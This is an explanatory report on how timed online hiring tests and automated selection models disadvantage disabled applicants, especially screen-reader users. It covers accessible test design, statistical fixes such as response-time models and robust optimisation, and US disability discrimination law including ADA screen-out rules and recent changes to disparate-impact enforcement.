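Some people know how to ask for extra time but decide not to. In *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people working in the technology industry, one intern described disclosing a disability early when applying for accessibility jobs. For other jobs, the intern waited until the employer had confirmed an offer, which is too late to ask for extra time on a hiring test. AFB also found that people disclosed at different points in the hiring process, and some never did.

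Luria and colleagues heard similar concerns. Several participants thought they had to either reveal a disability or do badly on part of the test. One spent most of their mental effort making sure their answers did not reveal their disability. A few saw an advantage in disclosure. One participant with a vision disability preferred to disclose early to avoid working for someone who would see it as a problem.

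An employer can reduce the risk by keeping requests for extra time away from the people who make hiring decisions. Test results should also not show who had extra time. The company that ran the GMAT used to mark such scores but agreed to stop after a disabled test-taker sued in 2000. Pennsylvania's civil service commission did not mark such scores on its lists of eligible candidates.

Some employers refuse few accommodation requests. According to Daley and colleagues, New York State's civil service department granted all but nine of the 2,443 requests it received in the first five years of a programme that began in the 1980s. Most requests involved seating or access to the building, and few involved special timing. Approval rates also exclude people who never asked.

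Candidates who do ask for an accommodation may not know what would help most. In Pennsylvania, when a candidate made an unusual request, a staff member who knew both the test and the job would call to describe what each involved. The call sometimes led to a better arrangement than the one requested. An online form with a single box for "25% extra time" does not allow such a conversation.

### Building a test that takes less time

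Accessible design helps people who never disclose a disability, because it changes the test for everyone. In the 40-question example, the employer could add headings, replace the mouse-only answer boxes with standard buttons and put each chart's data in a table. These changes might cut the screen-reader user's time per question from 80 seconds to 55.

| | Standard 30 minutes | With 25% extra time |
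|---|---|---|
| Original page | 17.6 | 22.4 |
| Repaired page | 25.6 | 32 |

Repairing the page raises the applicant's average score above the pass mark without any extra time. The applicant would then pass about 83% of the time, which is still well below the faster applicant's chance. Adding 25% extra time, which was not enough on the original page, lets the applicant reach every question.

The 25-second saving is an assumption, and an employer would have to measure the actual saving in a trial. It would be much smaller on some pages. The Disability Rights Commission's tests showed that blind people can take much longer than others even on accessible websites, so most employers will need to offer extra time as well.

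Furlano and colleagues recommend "universal design", which means anticipating people's different needs when developing a test. They give large print, shorter tests and breaks as examples, and expect such features to reduce the number of requests for accommodations. The USA Hire tests already have some of this flexibility. Applicants can use a screen reader, have another person read the questions aloud, enlarge the text or turn on captions without requesting an accommodation.

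A participant in the study by Luria and colleagues suggested a menu at the start of the test offering large type, audio instructions and extra time. Letting applicants choose extra time themselves would remove the need for medical documents and a decision by the employer. This would work well on a test that nearly everyone can finish, because few people would gain from the extra time. On a tightly timed test, every well-informed applicant would choose it, and the longer limit would become the standard one.

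Developers should make the test accessible before they set the time limit. If they set the limit by timing people who use a mouse and an ordinary screen, and later add a table or a longer text description so that screen-reader users can read a chart, those users will have more to listen to in the same time and may run out.

### Other ways to assess the same skill

Some tests are unsuitable for some applicants whatever the time limit. The Predictive Index test includes abstract reasoning questions about patterns in shapes, and the company says it is not appropriate for people who cannot see the shapes. The company also advises against having someone read the test aloud, because it is timed and relies on shapes. It says employers should use other selection procedures for these applicants, but the employer then has to find an alternative.

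Raised versions of the shapes may not solve the problem. Daley and colleagues warn that touch is so different from sight that a raised picture becomes a different question. It might be harder or easier, and the publisher would have to try it with blind people to find out.

A simpler option is to ask about the same skill in words. For example, an employer could test deductive reasoning by giving applicants a short set of written rules and asking which conclusion follows. OPM changed some of its exam's question types for disabled applicants, and Daley and colleagues report that the modified versions were about as reliable as the original. DeFreitas, of the US advisory service Job Accommodation Network, suggests that some employers could give a written test orally.

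An employer could also test applicants on a sample of the work. An applicant for an analyst's job might receive a small spreadsheet and have an hour to write down what it shows, using their own computer and software. Pennsylvania's commission similarly tried to let candidates show their skills as they would use them at work. A work sample avoids testing how quickly someone can learn an unfamiliar page, and the result is easier to relate to the job. But somebody has to mark each answer, which is expensive with thousands of applicants.

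US guidance on disability law also mentions other options, such as replacing the test with an interview or with evidence from someone's education, licences or work experience. *Pre-Employment Testing and the ADA* calls these substitutions "bold" and points out that they make ranking difficult. If most applicants have a score out of 40 and one has a good interview instead, there is no obvious way to rank that person against the others.

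The difficulty is much smaller when the employer uses the test only as a minimum standard, because the alternative then has to show only whether the applicant can reason well enough for the job, not their exact percentile. An employer that wants to rank everyone could give the alternative to a group of people who have also taken the usual test, and use their results to match the two scales. This takes a few hundred people, so it is more realistic for a test publisher than for one employer.

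## Changing how the selection model uses time

An employer that cannot change a test can still change how its selection model uses the results. This may cost much less than rebuilding the test page, and it can completely remove a direct penalty for slowness. But if an applicant ran out of time or could not read a chart, no calculation can recover the answers they would have given.

### Deleting completion time

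The simplest change is to stop giving completion times to the model. In the earlier ranking example, where time has a weight of −0.3, removing time moves the very accurate applicant who took 45 minutes from about 222nd place to about 11th. The order of the other applicants changes little, because the scores with and without time have a correlation of 0.96.

Deleting completion time works less well if another input carries the same information. Suppose the test software also counts long pauses, and this count has a correlation of 0.8 with completion time and none with accuracy. If the developer deletes time and retrains the model, the model gives the pause count a weight of −0.24. Someone whose pause count is as unusual as a 45-minute completion time then loses 1.2 points instead of 1.5. Trewin advises developers to ask which other inputs a disability might affect, and suggests testing models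 with cases that represent a wide range of disabled people. A developer could give the model two records with identical answers but different pause counts, and see whether the scores differ.

Deleting completion time also does not correct a test score that a time limit has already lowered. If the model also receives the number of unanswered questions, it may penalise the screen-reader user in the 40-question example twice for the same 18 blanks.

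Scoring each applicant by the percentage correct among the questions they reached would avoid this. But the slower applicant's score would be less certain, with a standard error of 8.5 percentage points for 22 questions compared with 6.3 for 40. The scores would also be misleading if the questions get harder during the test, because the slower applicant would have answered an easier set.

### Comparing each applicant with a personal baseline

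An employer that wants to keep some measure of speed could compare each applicant's completion time on the test with their time on a practice page. The model would receive the ratio of the two times instead of the completion time alone.

Suppose a typical applicant takes 20 seconds on a practice question and 40 on a test question. The table compares applicants who think equally fast but lose time in different ways.

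| What slows the applicant | Practice question | Average test question | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 2.0 | 20 seconds |
| Everything takes twice as long | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.0 | 40 seconds |
| Every question takes 40 seconds longer | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | 1.3 | 20 seconds |
| Everything takes twice as long, and unlabelled charts add 90 seconds to a quarter of the test questions | 40 seconds | 102.5 seconds | 2.6 | 62.5 seconds |

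Dividing the times removes a slowdown that multiplies every time by the same factor, while subtracting them removes one that adds the same number of seconds to every question. Neither removes the delay caused by the charts, because the practice page had no charts. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* describes the general problem that a question can take one person longer, relative to the other questions, than it takes the average person.

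Dividing test time by practice time may also remove the speed the employer wanted to measure. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), the psychometrician Wim van der Linden defines the time someone spends on a question as the amount of work it requires divided by the person's speed. If a person works at the same speed in the practice and the test, speed cancels out, and everyone has the same expected ratio however fast they think. To keep thinking speed in the measure, the employer would have to use practice questions that involve operating the page but no thought, and subtract practice time from test time.

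Applicants could also improve their ratio by deliberately working slowly on the practice page. Taking 40 seconds there instead of 20 would halve it. Honest applicants may have misleading baselines too, since a screen-reader user may explore the practice page carefully and then move through the test much faster. A baseline also doesn't help applicants who run out of time to answer questions, unless the employer uses it to set a longer limit.

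### Estimating speed and ability separately

Psychologists have a more thorough way to separate speed from ability. Their best-known method, from van der Linden's *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2005), uses each person's response time and answer on every question to estimate their speed and ability. An employer could then score applicants only on ability.

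The part of the model that deals with time is this equation:

f(tᵢⱼ) = [αᵢ ÷ (tᵢⱼ√(2π))] × exp{−½[αᵢ(ln tᵢⱼ − (βᵢ − τⱼ))]²}

- tᵢⱼ is the time that applicant j spends on question i, and ln tᵢⱼ is its natural logarithm.
- f(tᵢⱼ) is the probability density, which shows how likely times close to tᵢⱼ are.
- βᵢ is the question's time intensity, or how much time it tends to take.
- τⱼ is the applicant's speed. A higher value means a faster applicant.
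- αᵢ describes how closely times on the question cluster. The standard deviation of the log times is 1/αᵢ.

The logarithm of the time follows a bell curve centred on βᵢ − τⱼ. The logarithm suits response times because they cannot be negative and a few are usually very long.

Suppose βᵢ is 3.69, the natural logarithm of 40. An applicant of average speed (τⱼ = 0) has a median time of 40 seconds. A screen-reader user who takes twice as long has a speed of −0.69 and a median time of 80 seconds. If αᵢ is 2, about two-thirds of the average applicant's times on such questions fall between 24 and 66 seconds.

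A separate equation gives the probability of a right answer:

pᵢ(θⱼ) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × Φ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the applicant's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the question distinguishes between more and less able applicants, and cᵢ is the chance that a guess is right. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With aᵢ = 1, bᵢ = 0 and cᵢ = 0.25, an applicant of average ability has a 63% chance of answering correctly, and one a standard deviation above average has an 88% chance.

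The second equation does not include time, so a right answer counts the same whether it took 40 seconds or 80. The equation also accounts for difficulty, which corrects for the slower applicant having answered easier questions. The analyst has to treat unreached questions as missing, not wrong. In the 2009 paper, van der Linden similarly distinguishes completing a question from answering it correctly.

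The model also shows why total time can be a poor measure of speed. Van der Linden describes an earlier study of an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Ability and speed were unrelated there, but more able people spent longer on the test because they got harder questions, which tended to take more time. An employer that rewarded quick completion of such a test would have penalised the more able applicants.

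#### How speed can still affect the ability score

Speed can still affect the ability score under this model. The model also describes how ability and speed vary together among test-takers, and the usual estimation method uses this relation when estimating ability. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* counts this as an advantage, because response times can make the ability estimate more precise. But when someone is slow because they use a screen reader, it lets their disability affect the ability score again, with response time as the proxy.

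Before considering the answers, the model expects an applicant's ability to be:

expected ability = (σ_θτ ÷ σ_τ²) × τⱼ

σ_θτ is the covariance of ability and speed, σ_τ² is the variance of speed, and the averages of both are set to zero. Suppose ability and speed have a correlation of 0.3, and an applicant is three standard deviations slower than average. The model expects this person's ability to be 0.9 standard deviations below average. If the answers alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5, the final estimate is about 0.19 standard deviations lower than for someone of average speed who gave identical answers. The developer can avoid this by estimating ability from the answers alone.

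#### What the model assumes

The model's main assumptions are reasonable for many tests, but an inaccessible page can break all of them.

| Assumption | How an inaccessible test can break it |
|---|---|
| Each person works at a constant speed | A screen-reader user speeds up after learning the layout, or slows down from fatigue |
| A question has the same time intensity for everyone | An unlabelled chart takes extra time only for some people |
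| Once we know a person's ability and speed, the time on a question tells us nothing more about whether the answer is right | The same chart leads to slow, wrong answers |
| The time limit is generous | The applicant runs out of time or rushes |

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes a version of the model that lets a person's speed change during the test. This could account for gradual learning or fatigue, but estimating a separate delay for every question would be much harder, because each applicant answers each question only once.

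The time limit matters because people can trade accuracy for speed. To finish 40 questions in 30 minutes, the screen-reader user would have to spend 45 seconds on each instead of 80, and would probably make more mistakes. The model would then estimate the ability this person showed while rushing. Van der Linden acknowledges that test scores reflect both people's ability and their decisions about speed, and calls this a fairness issue when some versions of a test force people to work faster.

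Unreadable content is a more basic problem because it lowers scores even when time is unlimited. If a screen reader cannot describe the charts in 10 of the 40 questions, someone who would normally get 80% right has to guess on those ten. With four choices each, the expected score falls from 32 to 26.5. The model cannot distinguish these wrong answers from ones caused by a lack of ability.

The time equation fitted well when van der Linden applied it to 2,000 people's times on 48 questions from a US armed services aptitude test. This is good evidence that the equation works for the typical test-taker, but the fit would look almost the same if it were badly wrong for ten of the 2,000. The full model requires estimating five values for each question, or 200 for a 40-question test, so it suits a test publisher better than a single employer.

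### Bias mitigation with disability labels

Machine-learning researchers have developed general methods for reducing bias by adjusting the training data, the training process or the finished model's scores. Trewin recommends using IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free collection of such methods, when the developer has information about disability.

Reweighting changes how much each past applicant counts in the training data. Suppose an employer hired 200 of 1,000 past applicants, including only 4 of the 50 who were disabled. If hiring had been unrelated to disability, it would have hired 10 of the 50. The developer therefore gives each of the four a weight of 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, and each of the 46 rejected disabled applicants a weight of 40 ÷ 46, or 0.87. The model then trains on weighted data in which disabled and non-disabled applicants have the same hiring rate.

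Giving the four successful disabled applicants more weight does not help the five users of assistive technology if the employer rejected all five. The four may have used a mouse and finished quickly, in which case weighting them more heavily does not teach the model that slow applicants can be good. Labelling assistive technology specifically would not solve this either, because the developer would have no successful user to give more weight.

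Adversarial training changes the training process. The developer trains one model to predict job performance and a second, the adversary, to guess from the first model's scores who is disabled. The first model tries to minimise:

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The value of λ sets how much accuracy the first model loses to make the adversary fail. If the adversary cannot do better than chance, the scores carry little information about disability.

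With a very small group, the adversary has little effect. If five people in 1,000 use assistive technology, an adversary that always guesses "no" is right 99.5% of the time. Even a perfect adversary would gain only 0.045 bits of information per applicant, compared with 1 bit if the group were half the applicants. The developer could raise λ or give the five people more weight, but the model might then overfit to them.

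A developer could also add points to disabled applicants' finished scores. This requires a label for every new applicant, whereas the other two methods need labels only for the training data. The right number of points also varies by applicant. In the ranking example, someone who took 45 minutes lost 1.5 points because of time, someone who took 35 lost 0.75, and a disabled applicant who finished in 25 lost none.

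### Modelling limitations instead of disability

Buyl and colleagues identify the variety of ways a disability might affect an application as the main technical problem. Slides from their 2022 conference presentation give three examples: needing more time for a test, avoiding eye contact in an interview, and having a résumé gap after a long illness. A correction for one of these would do nothing for the others.

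One proposal is to model the limitations that may result from a disability. The developer would ask which limitations to consider, how much each matters for the assessment, and how to accommodate it. On a reasoning test, for example, one limitation might be having to hear the answer choices one at a time. This has no bearing on reasoning, so the system could ignore completion time for that applicant. An applicant who cannot see charts would need different questions.

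Buyl and colleagues also warn that such a model could be too vague to be useful or too rigid to allow for nuance. An employer who knows only that an applicant "needs more time" does not know how much to give, and a fixed figure such as "25% more time" will be wrong for many people. The researchers also raise ethical concerns about standardising people's limitations. The proposal depends on applicants disclosing a limitation, though they might find this easier than naming a diagnosis.

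They doubt that software could adjust decisions automatically, and give depression as an example of a condition that would make this difficult. They suggest instead that the software recommend accommodations to a human recruiter, and that auditors check it for patterns of bias. Of the 82 sets of AI ethics guidelines they examined, only 27% mentioned disabled people, and none recognised the opportunity to involve them actively in developing ethical principles.

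Buyl and colleagues present these ideas as starting points for research, and tests of any of these methods on disabled applicants' response times are still hard to find. Recent studies of disability and hiring have used other data. Wang and colleagues measured how language models choose between résumés, and *ABLEIST* (2025) concerns bias in hiring scenarios that language models generate. Glazko and colleagues tested written instructions to GPT-4 as a remedy, but an instruction to be fair gives a model no information about how much of a 45-minute completion time an applicant spent looking for the answer buttons.

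### Training without disability labels

Some methods try to protect small groups without knowing who belongs to them. For small groups, it seems too optimistic to argue, as an article from Tech Policy Press does, that the technology to detect and correct bias against disabled people already exists.

One of the best-known methods is distributionally robust optimisation, which Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) apply in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A model can have a low average loss and still do very badly for a small group. The robust method considers many ways of giving some training records more weight than others, and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

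worst-case loss = max E_Q[loss], over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

P is the training data with equal weights, Q is a reweighted version, and E_Q is the average under the new weights. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P, and r is the largest departure allowed. The developer chooses α, the share of the data that the smallest protected group makes up, and sets r accordingly:

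r = (1/α − 1)²

The average loss of any group at least that large then cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

| Smallest protected group | r |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 |
| 10% | 81 |
| 1% | 9,801 |
| 0.5%, or five in 1,000 | 39,601 |

For five people in 1,000, r is 199², or 39,601. This places no restriction on the weights, because with 1,000 records even putting all the weight on one person gives a divergence of only 999. The method would therefore minimise the largest individual loss. Setting r to 199 would be just enough to put all the weight on five people, but they would be whichever five the model predicted worst.

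Those five would probably not be the users of assistive technology. Suppose the model underestimates the users' job performance by 1.3 points, and its errors for everyone else follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Almost 200 of the other 995 people would then have larger errors than the users by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that unusual or corrupted records can easily resemble a minority group.

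The method can also miss exclusion entirely. If the training data consist of past hiring decisions, and the employer rejected all five users, a model that predicts their rejection is correct and has a low loss on their records. The method ignores records with low losses, so it would not change the pattern.

The robust method has worked for larger groups. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, people left a system when it served them badly, so each new model had less data about them. Ordinary training eventually failed the minority group, but the robust method kept its accuracy at about 75% even when the group made up 1% of users. They also tested autocomplete software for tweets. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, while satisfaction for other tweets fell slightly.

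Neither experiment involved decisions about people's careers. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, partly because the groups it protects may not match those that have faced discrimination. The same mismatch could occur in hiring.

### Referring unusual cases to a person

A selection system could also refer applicants with unusual records to a human reviewer instead of scoring them automatically. This is one way to answer Trewin's call for systems that recognise and handle outliers. The system only has to detect times so unusual that the score may be unreliable, and does not have to infer who is disabled.

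The number of referrals can be manageable. In the opening section's example, about 55 of 1,000 applicants took more than an hour, including all five who used assistive technology. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 55 takes about 18 hours of staff time. Referring the other 50 does little harm, because they only get a second look.

But Buyl and colleagues caution that human intervention is costly and "not necessarily better". A reviewer who sees only a low score and a long completion time has the same information as the model and may draw the same conclusion.

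Response times for individual questions would help. The time equation predicts how long an applicant should take on each question, given their usual speed. Suppose a screen-reader user is expected to take 80 seconds on each question with a chart but takes 240. If αᵢ is 2, the log of each of these times is 2.2 standard deviations above its expected value. The reviewer could open those questions with a screen reader, find that the charts have no descriptions, and leave the questions out of the score. If too few questions remained, the employer could offer a work sample or an untimed version of the test.

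The reviewer might also suspect cheating. Van der Linden notes that large changes in speed can come from design flaws in the test or misbehaviour by the test taker, and some employers already use time limits to detect cheating. A note such as "irregular timing" could therefore count against an applicant before the review begins. The employer could reduce this risk by keeping the referral out of the recruiter's file and allowing the review to raise a score but not lower it.

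The employer should also check whether the applicants it refers for review advance as often as others with the same accuracy. If half of all applicants with 80% accuracy normally reach the next stage, but only a tenth of equally accurate referred applicants do, the referral has become another penalty for being slow. Late reviews can have the same effect, so they have to finish before the employer fills its interview places.

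## What discrimination law says about timed and automated tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) is the main US law on testing disabled job applicants. It covers employers with at least 15 employees, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it.

The EEOC's *Tips for Workers*, a leaflet about hiring software, gives an example of how the Act applies to a timed test. Job applicants must take a timed maths test on a keyboard. Angela has severe arthritis and cannot type quickly, so she will fail the test without an accommodation, even though the job does not require fast typing. The leaflet suggests letting her speak her answers or giving her more time.

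### How the ADA applies to a timed test

The ADA restricts any selection criterion that "screens out or tends to screen out an individual with a disability". According to the EEOC's 2022 guidance for employers, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms*, a criterion screens someone out if a disability lowers their performance on it, or stops them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. Screening someone out is unlawful if they could do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one.

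Angela's case meets each part of this definition. Her arthritis lowers her score, she is rejected because of that score, and she could do the work. The employer need not have intended to exclude her. The same reasoning would apply if a speed bonus or a trained model had lowered her score.

Another rule concerns test format. Corada's *Title I Technical Assistance Manual*, a copy of an EEOC manual, explains that employers must not require people to use an impaired sensory, manual or speaking skill in a test unless the test is designed to measure that skill. Angela's employer wants to measure maths, so her result should not depend on how well she can use her fingers. An employer hiring a typist could reasonably test typing.

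The manual allows a time limit if speed is one of the skills the test is designed to measure. But an employer should not reject a disabled person because of the result unless the test measures a particular speed that an essential part of the job requires. Even then, the employer has to consider whether an accommodation would let the person work fast enough. An employer who says that a reasoning test measures "mental speed" would therefore also have to explain what speed the job requires and how the test measures it.

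Courts used similar reasoning before the ADA existed. In *Stutts v. Freeman* (1983), the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had refused to train a labourer with dyslexia as a heavy-equipment operator because of his score on the General Aptitude Test Battery, the tightly timed test described earlier. Tests that did not require reading had shown he was capable. A federal appeals court ruled against the company because the test could not accurately reflect his abilities. The case concerned reading rather than speed, and it was decided under an older law that covers federal bodies.

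#### Asking for an accommodation

Under EEOC guidance, an applicant who tells the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult has requested an accommodation, even without using any legal phrase. If the need is not obvious, the employer may ask for medical documents, which it must keep confidential and separate from the personnel file. The employer must provide an accommodation unless doing so would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense.

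The employer can choose a different accommodation from the one the applicant requested, but it has to be effective. A standard offer of 25% extra time would often be ineffective, because many people who use assistive technology need more.

The manual says employers generally have to provide an accommodation only if they know before the test that it is needed, but it makes an exception for people who could not have known they would need one. In its example, a woman with a visual impairment usually reads print with a lens, but finds when she receives the test that the contrast between paper and ink is too low for the lens to help. She can ask for an accommodation then, and the employer has to provide one.

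A screen-reader user who discovers on the third question that the answer buttons do not work is in much the same position. This makes it hard to defend the US Office of Personnel Management's rule that anyone who starts a test without an accommodation must finish it without one. The EEOC's guidance goes further than the manual and recommends training staff to handle retest requests from people who have already received a poor result.

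An employer is still responsible when it uses an outside test company. If an applicant tells the test company that a medical condition is making the test difficult, and the company does nothing, the employer is probably liable even if it never heard about the problem.

#### Questions about disability before a job offer

The ADA also bans medical examinations and questions likely to reveal a disability until the employer has made a conditional job offer. Employers can still ask whether an applicant needs an accommodation for the hiring process.

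The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before making a job offer. An ordinary maths test does not break this rule just because it records how long an applicant takes, but software that inferred a disability from the applicant's key presses probably would. Under the EEOC's guidance, employers may not use a tool before an offer if it could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions.

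The American ban also complicates one of the best ways to find out whether a test excludes people, because asking all applicants whether they used a screen reader is likely to reveal a disability. The EEOC has long allowed voluntary questions that support affirmative action for disabled people, so an employer could ask as part of such a programme. Employers can avoid the problem by recruiting disabled people to try the test separately, before any applicant takes it.

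### Why one person can bring a claim

The ADA protects "an individual", so one applicant can bring a screen-out claim without showing that a test rejects disabled people at a higher rate. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), a federal appeals court said that someone suing under the Act could show an adverse effect on himself instead of on a group. (Gonzales, a police officer with diabetes, lost because he could not show that he was qualified for the job.)

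Impact ratios are unreliable for very small groups, as the earlier calculations showed, and the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, do not apply to disability discrimination. An employer cannot defeat Angela's claim by showing that other disabled applicants passed, because those applicants may not have arthritis or may not need to type slowly. The EEOC's guidance therefore warns that a vendor's claim that its tool is "bias-free" usually refers to race, sex and similar characteristics.

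The same applies to an employer that rejects people with long employment gaps. Such a rule can meet the four-fifths threshold, but the EEOC uses a nearly identical rule as an example of screening out. A single applicant who could do the job but has a gap because of medical treatment may have a claim.

An individual still needs evidence. The screen-reader user in the 40-question example could use the test records to show that most of their answers were correct but that they never reached many of the questions. An expert could test the page with a screen reader and measure the delay. Without the test records, the applicant might know only that an automated email arrived the next morning. Applicants also usually have to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or within 300 days where a state or local law also applies.

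### When an employer can justify the test

An employer can defend a criterion that screens someone out if it is "job related and consistent with business necessity". Under the ADA, the employer also has to show that a reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. A separate defence covers safety requirements.

The case for allowing this defence is strong. Most useful tests reject somebody, and employers must be able to turn away people who cannot do the work. A test may predict performance well across thousands of employees. If every applicant could avoid it by showing that a disability had lowered their score, employers might rely instead on interviews and personal impressions, which can be worse for disabled people.

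Evidence that a test works for most people does not show that it works for a particular disabled applicant. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that requires applicants to score 90% on a memory game. The game may measure memory accurately in the general population, but a blind person with an excellent memory cannot play it. The employer has to justify how it applied the criterion, not just the test as a whole.

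In Angela's case, a study linking maths scores to job performance would justify testing her maths but not making her type. An employer could justify a time limit if the job required calculations at a certain speed and she could not do them fast enough even when speaking her answers.

The case is harder when an applicant never asked for extra time. The rule on screening out does not mention a request, but the employer can argue that it would have fixed the problem if it had known about it. This argument is weaker if the application page did not mention the time limit or explain how to request extra time.

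### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC removed its 2022 guidance from its website in January 2025, along with other guidance on AI. It does not appear to have formally rescinded the document. The guidance never had the force of law, and its main rules come from the ADA and existing regulations, so employers have the same duties as before. But the removal makes it less clear how actively the current commission would apply those duties to software.

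A larger change concerns disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because it disproportionately harms a group, even unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end this form of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026), the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases a month later. In June 2026, the agency adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

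On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department went further in a legal opinion written for the EEOC. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the commission's approach to Title VII is unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

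The opinion argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. To avoid this, the opinion says, courts should treat unequal results only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It proposes three limits:

- An employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.
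- The person suing has to prove that the specific practice caused the unequal results.
- That person also has to identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and cause less inequality.

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how disparate-impact cases are proved and misreads the statute's text and purpose. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that no court had adopted its proposed limits when the firm wrote.

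#### What this means for disability claims

The opinion never mentions the ADA, and its main argument does not easily extend to disability. It excludes age discrimination because age is not a "suspect class", a category, such as race, for which courts examine government distinctions especially closely. The Supreme Court has treated disability similarly since *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). An employer that gives Angela more time because of her arthritis is also doing what the ADA requires, so there is no comparable conflict between avoiding liability and treating everyone identically.

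The two laws also work differently:

| | Title VII disparate impact | ADA screen-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who the practice has to affect | A group | An individual or a group |
| The employer's defence | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | The same, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |
| Finding a fairer method | The person suing has to identify one | The employer has to consider accommodations |
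| Uniform Guidelines | Apply | Do not apply |

The opinion could still affect disability cases. Title VII and the ADA both use the phrase "job related and consistent with business necessity", so an employer might ask a court to apply the opinion's loose reading of it to the ADA. If the court agreed, a timed aptitude test would be much easier to defend, although the employer would still have to deal with accommodations.

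The executive order could also affect disability claims, because the Supreme Court said in *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003) that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADA. Federal officials might therefore give low priority to a complaint that a time limit screens out disabled people. A complaint that an employer refused a request for extra time is less likely to be affected, because failure to accommodate is a separate kind of discrimination. Reduced enforcement may therefore do the most harm to people who did not know they needed to ask for extra time.

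The EEOC still enforces the ADA. The EEOC (2026) announced in May that Lori's Gifts, a chain of hospital gift shops, would pay $600,000 to settle a lawsuit over screening criteria and pre-hire questions. In September, it announced a $65,000 settlement with Damar Services over the rejection of a deaf applicant for a housekeeping job. Neither announcement concerns a timed online test. The commission had not brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI even before the executive order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

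Applicants can still sue privately once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and the agency has closed it or given them permission to sue. They have to find a lawyer and pay for experts, which is difficult when the loss is one job they might not have got anyway.

### California, New York City and Colorado

California has the most explicit rules on timed software. Under regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, an automated system that measures reaction time, dexterity or other abilities may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may need to provide an accommodation. Similar provisions cover software that analyses facial expressions or tone of voice.

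The rules cover any computational process that makes or helps make an employment decision, so they can apply to a simple test with a preset pass mark as well as to machine learning. They do not ban employers from measuring speed, but they may treat a game or puzzle likely to reveal a disability as a medical inquiry, which California generally bans before a job offer.

Employers do not have to carry out an impact assessment, but according to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026), they can use anti-bias testing as part of their defence, and the quality, scope and results of that testing matter, as does how they responded to the results. If a blind applicant brought a claim, a trial with several screen readers would be much more relevant than a report that compared only men with women.

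New York City's yearly bias audits calculate impact ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so they do not cover disability. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Five users of assistive technology among 1,000 applicants would be 0.5%, so adding disability to the audit under the same rules would not ensure that anyone examined their results.

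The city also requires employers to notify applicants at least ten business days before using such a tool and to explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. This notice could help someone who needs extra time. The audit law does not itself require the employer to offer an alternative, but other disability laws still apply.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including discrimination based on disability. The legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and providing human review. An explanation might help an applicant discover that completion time mattered, but it protects applicants less than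 a duty to prevent discrimination would. Colorado's older discrimination law still applies.

### Lawsuits and complaints about hiring software

In the main American disputes over AI hiring tools, no court has yet found that a tool unlawfully excluded disabled people. The disputes do show what applicants argue and how companies respond.

#### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) describes an earlier ruling in which the court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly be an agent of the employers that used it. Test vendors may therefore be liable themselves, even though they do not hire anyone.

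In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs correct it, HR Dive reported. In the new version, they alleged that hiring algorithms can reject applicants by using signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment, as proxies for health.

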